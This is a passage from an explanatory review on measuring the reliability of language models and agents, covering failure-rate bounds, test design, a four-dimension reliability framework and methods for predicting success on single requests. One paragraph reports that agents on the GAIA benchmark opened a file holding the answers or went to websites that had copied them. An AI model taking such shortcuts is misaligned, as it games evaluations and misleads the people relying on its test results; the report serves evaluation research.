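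Removing many faults may not make a system much more reliable. Zhao cites a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Such faults still turn up because many customers run the same product, and across 1,000 installations each would appear about once in five years. Removing 100 of them would lower the failure rate of one installation by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure there every five years would lower it by 0.2.

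*PQR* (2026), an example of failure-seeking testing, generates realistic customer questions intended to make a question-answering agent fail. Three language models then judge the agent's answers. Their verdicts matched those of three e-commerce experts 77% of the time, which may be good enough to give developers a list of likely failures to inspect. But an agent's failure rate on these questions does not measure how often ordinary customers would see a failure.

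A test can serve both purposes if the tester corrects for the choice of cases. The system in the opening section's example fails 1% of task A requests and 20% of task B requests. Someone looking for failures might run 500 of each and see about 105 failures, or 10.5%. Weighting the two rates for the user who sends 95% A requests gives 1.95%, the failure rate that user would experience. Weighting can't correct for kinds of request that the tester left out.

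### What a reliability claim has to state

A failure rate means little without a description of the use. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a company that uses a language model to answer customers' billing questions.

| Part of the claim | Billing example |
|---|---|
| User | The company's customers, with their usual mix of billing questions |
| Conditions | One version of the service, which can read account summaries and policies but cannot change accounts |
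| Unit of use | One conversation about a billing dispute, ending in an answer, a referral, abandonment or a set limit |
| Failure | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
| Judge of failure | Written rules or a language model, checked against cases that experts have reviewed |
| Period of validity | Until a review date, or earlier if the service, its customers or the scoring changes |

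Measured reliability can change considerably with the unit measured and the definition of failure. If 1% of replies are wrong and errors are independent, about 10% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one wrong reply. If a service gives wrong advice in 1% of conversations and refers another 15% to staff, its failure rate is 1% or 16%, depending on whether a referral counts as a failure.

The claim also needs an acceptable failure rate and a standard of evidence. In Zhao's example, the company will accept the service only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations fail.

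### How many trials it takes

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so the bound is approximately

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If failures occur, the tester needs more trials to support the same claim.

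| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 770 | About 7,800 |

The tester should choose a row before starting, because adding trials after each failure until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

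Short tests also reject many good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of the time meets the 1% requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the tester allows three failures in 770 trials, the system's chance of passing rises to about 46%.

In the billing example, Zhao supposes that the estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The company should not accept the service on this evidence because the bound is above 2.5%, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%. A sample of about 700 independent conversations would give this bound. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

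A user may care more about the chance of getting through a period of use without any failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate this by combining test results with assumptions about the failure rate before testing. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, then after n trials without a failure, the chance that the next m also succeed is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If all success rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the chance of 300 more successes after 300 in a row is 301/601, or about 50%. Under another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, the chance is about 71%. Because any single starting assumption is hard to justify, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a set of them and report the range of results. Their method assumes that each task starts in a new session, so it does not apply to agents that carry memory from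 one task to the next.

### What can make the bound wrong

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. Replies in the same conversation are often related, since an early misunderstanding can spoil the later ones. If m replies in each conversation have correlation ρ, then n replies provide roughly as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 conversations of ten replies each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 replies count as about 55. If none of them fails, the upper bound is about 5.5% instead of 1%. Running 30 questions ten times each has the same problem when a model tends to repeat its successes and failures.

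A wrong operational profile can distort the result even more. Suppose a system succeeds in all 285 trials of task A and all 15 trials of task B. For a user who sends 95% A requests and 5% B requests, the failure rate is probably below 1%. But 15 successes on task B rule out only failure rates above about 18%, so for a user with the opposite mix, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 18%, or about 17%.

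The profile has to include the different ways people phrase a request. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Testing only one version of each request could therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of how often users would see a failure.

Mistakes by the judge matter most when failures are rare. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, 300 trials with no recorded failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%. If it wrongly marks 5% of good answers as failures, even a perfect system would appear to fail about 15 times in 300.

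A bound applies only to the version the tester used. Zhao notes that a service can change when its developer alters the model, its hidden instructions, the documents it searches or the rules that decide which model answers. After an update, earlier results remain useful if the tester can put an upper limit on the share of requests it broke. If the update broke at most 2% of requests, a previous upper bound of 1% on the failure rate becomes about 3%.

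### Four dimensions of agent reliability

A failure rate also leaves out how an agent fails. Two file-management agents might each complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder while the other sometimes deletes shared documents. This example comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026), which proposes twelve measures of agents' behaviour. The paper groups them into four dimensions drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

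| Dimension | What they measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed |
| | Types of action | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
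| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Changed environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Reworded instructions | The same ratio after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the calibration error |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of the agent's confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
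| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, when they occur |

An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task, or fails on all five, scores 1 for outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on four of the five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

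The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

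Each model attempted every task five times, with randomness turned off where possible. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for rule violations.

### How reliability changed as accuracy rose

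Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The table shows six of the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, from least to most accurate.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Consistency overall | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
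| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 66.5% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

More accurate agents tend to be more reliable on this measure, with a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and reliability across all 15 agents. Reliability varies over a much narrower range than accuracy, partly because even the weakest agents score highly for robustness. Between the first and last rows, the share of failed tasks falls by 76%, from 83.3% to 20%, and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 falls by 52%, from 0.31 to 0.15. By this comparison, reliability improved substantially, but more slowly than accuracy.

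The measures also depend on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent of it. An agent with 95% accuracy cannot score below 0.81 for outcome consistency, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. The least accurate agent in the table scores 0.80 because it fails consistently. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it failed. With 95% accuracy and 95% confidence, it would score 0.95.

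The individual measures are more informative than the overall score. Agents usually took similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Most performed well despite tool faults and changed data formats, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded, especially on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated, but their confidence was not always better at distinguishing the tasks they had failed from those they had completed. On this measure, the most accurate agent on the Princeton tracker had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance.

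Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which the team acknowledges may be unreliable.

### Corrections, objections and later work

The first version of the paper used a wrong formula for outcome consistency. It gave a score of 0 to any task whose runs did not all agree, so four successes in five counted the same as three. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75%. With the corrected formula, the averages on the tracker range from 55 to 87%.

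The Princeton team also found that agents could access the GAIA answers. The answers were in a file in a folder the agents could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that had copied the answers. After closing these loopholes and adding newer models, the team still found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

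Rabanser and colleagues accept in principle that separate reliability measures will become unnecessary once agents are accurate enough, but they think agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9 to 99.999% accuracy. By the 3/n rule, showing 99.999% accuracy would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The 26 tasks from τ-bench are far too few, since even an agent that never failed on them could fail on up to 11% of similar tasks.

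Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is not very useful. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that some randomness can help an agent that has to prepare for the worst case. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can easily beat a player who always chooses rock.

Engineers define reliability as the probability of failure-free use, which is different from what the reliability score measures. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet suit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what mix of tasks agents will face. Zhao thinks language models should be held to the same definition, even though it is harder to apply to them, but agrees that a full method for agents still has to be developed. A company that can describe its own tasks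 and failures, as in the billing example, can already start estimating a failure rate.

Later papers extend the four dimensions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports each measure separately and recommends setting minimum scores before testing. It also recommends recording recurring failures and how long an agent takes to return to a safe state.

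### Predicting success on a single request

Users cannot use a failure rate alone, even a well-supported one, to predict which requests will fail. The method by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, described earlier, estimates the chance of success on each request from ratings of its demands.

The ratings-based predictor improves on a method that needs more computation mostly in calibration. On new tasks, it had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for a Llama model that the team had trained to predict success from the text of the question. Its average calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.075 for the Llama model. Once the ratings were available, training the predictor for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, while training the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings were less useful on entirely new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models,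 for which AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 lower than on familiar material.

Microsoft's article says the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint reports an AUROC for GPT-4o of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. The article's 88% may be the 0.88 AUROC, which would make its wording misleading, because an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right.

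Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 requests right, and a user wants to find half of the 20 failures by checking the answers with the lowest predicted chance of success. If the predictions for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the user would have to check about 19 answers with an AUROC of 0.81 and 24 with 0.75, compared with 50 if they chose at random. The other 10 failures would still go unnoticed.

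Other methods use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a linear formula to predict success on mathematics and programming problems from a model's activations before it began to answer. A company could use such predictions to send each request to the model most likely to succeed, but ordinary chatbot users have no access to the activations.

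Users can ask a model to predict its own success, but the answers are often too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All overestimated their success rate, although newer Claude models did so less. The test did not let models reason before estimating, because they could have used that reasoning to solve the task.

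Asking a model to rate its confidence after it finishes a task does not reliably help either. Rabanser and colleagues found that on τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings identified failures no better than chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models showed some ability to identify their failures.

### Which measures a user could act on

A failure rate for a familiar task, such as "about one in 50 billing conversations ends in wrong advice", is probably the easiest measure to understand. A user can weigh that rate against the harm a mistake would do. An overall reliability score of 0.87 is harder to use, because users can't tell from it how many failures to expect or what to do about them. None of these papers tests whether its measures help users make better decisions.

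Some of the separate measures can help a user decide what to do. If an agent's outcomes vary between runs, the user can run it again and compare the results. If it scores low on reworded instructions, the user can ask important questions in more than one way. Good discrimination would let the user check only the answers the agent is least confident in.

Users can also test a system themselves on past requests whose correct answers they know. Thirty requests are usually enough to expose a poor system, since one that fails 10% of the time has a 96% chance of failing at least once. But if all 30 succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. At 20 requests a day, that is about five months, and the developer might well update the model before then.

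Companies can collect that evidence faster by pooling many users' requests, as long as they report results separately for each kind of work. How much evidence they need depends on whether a person reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it acts without supervision.
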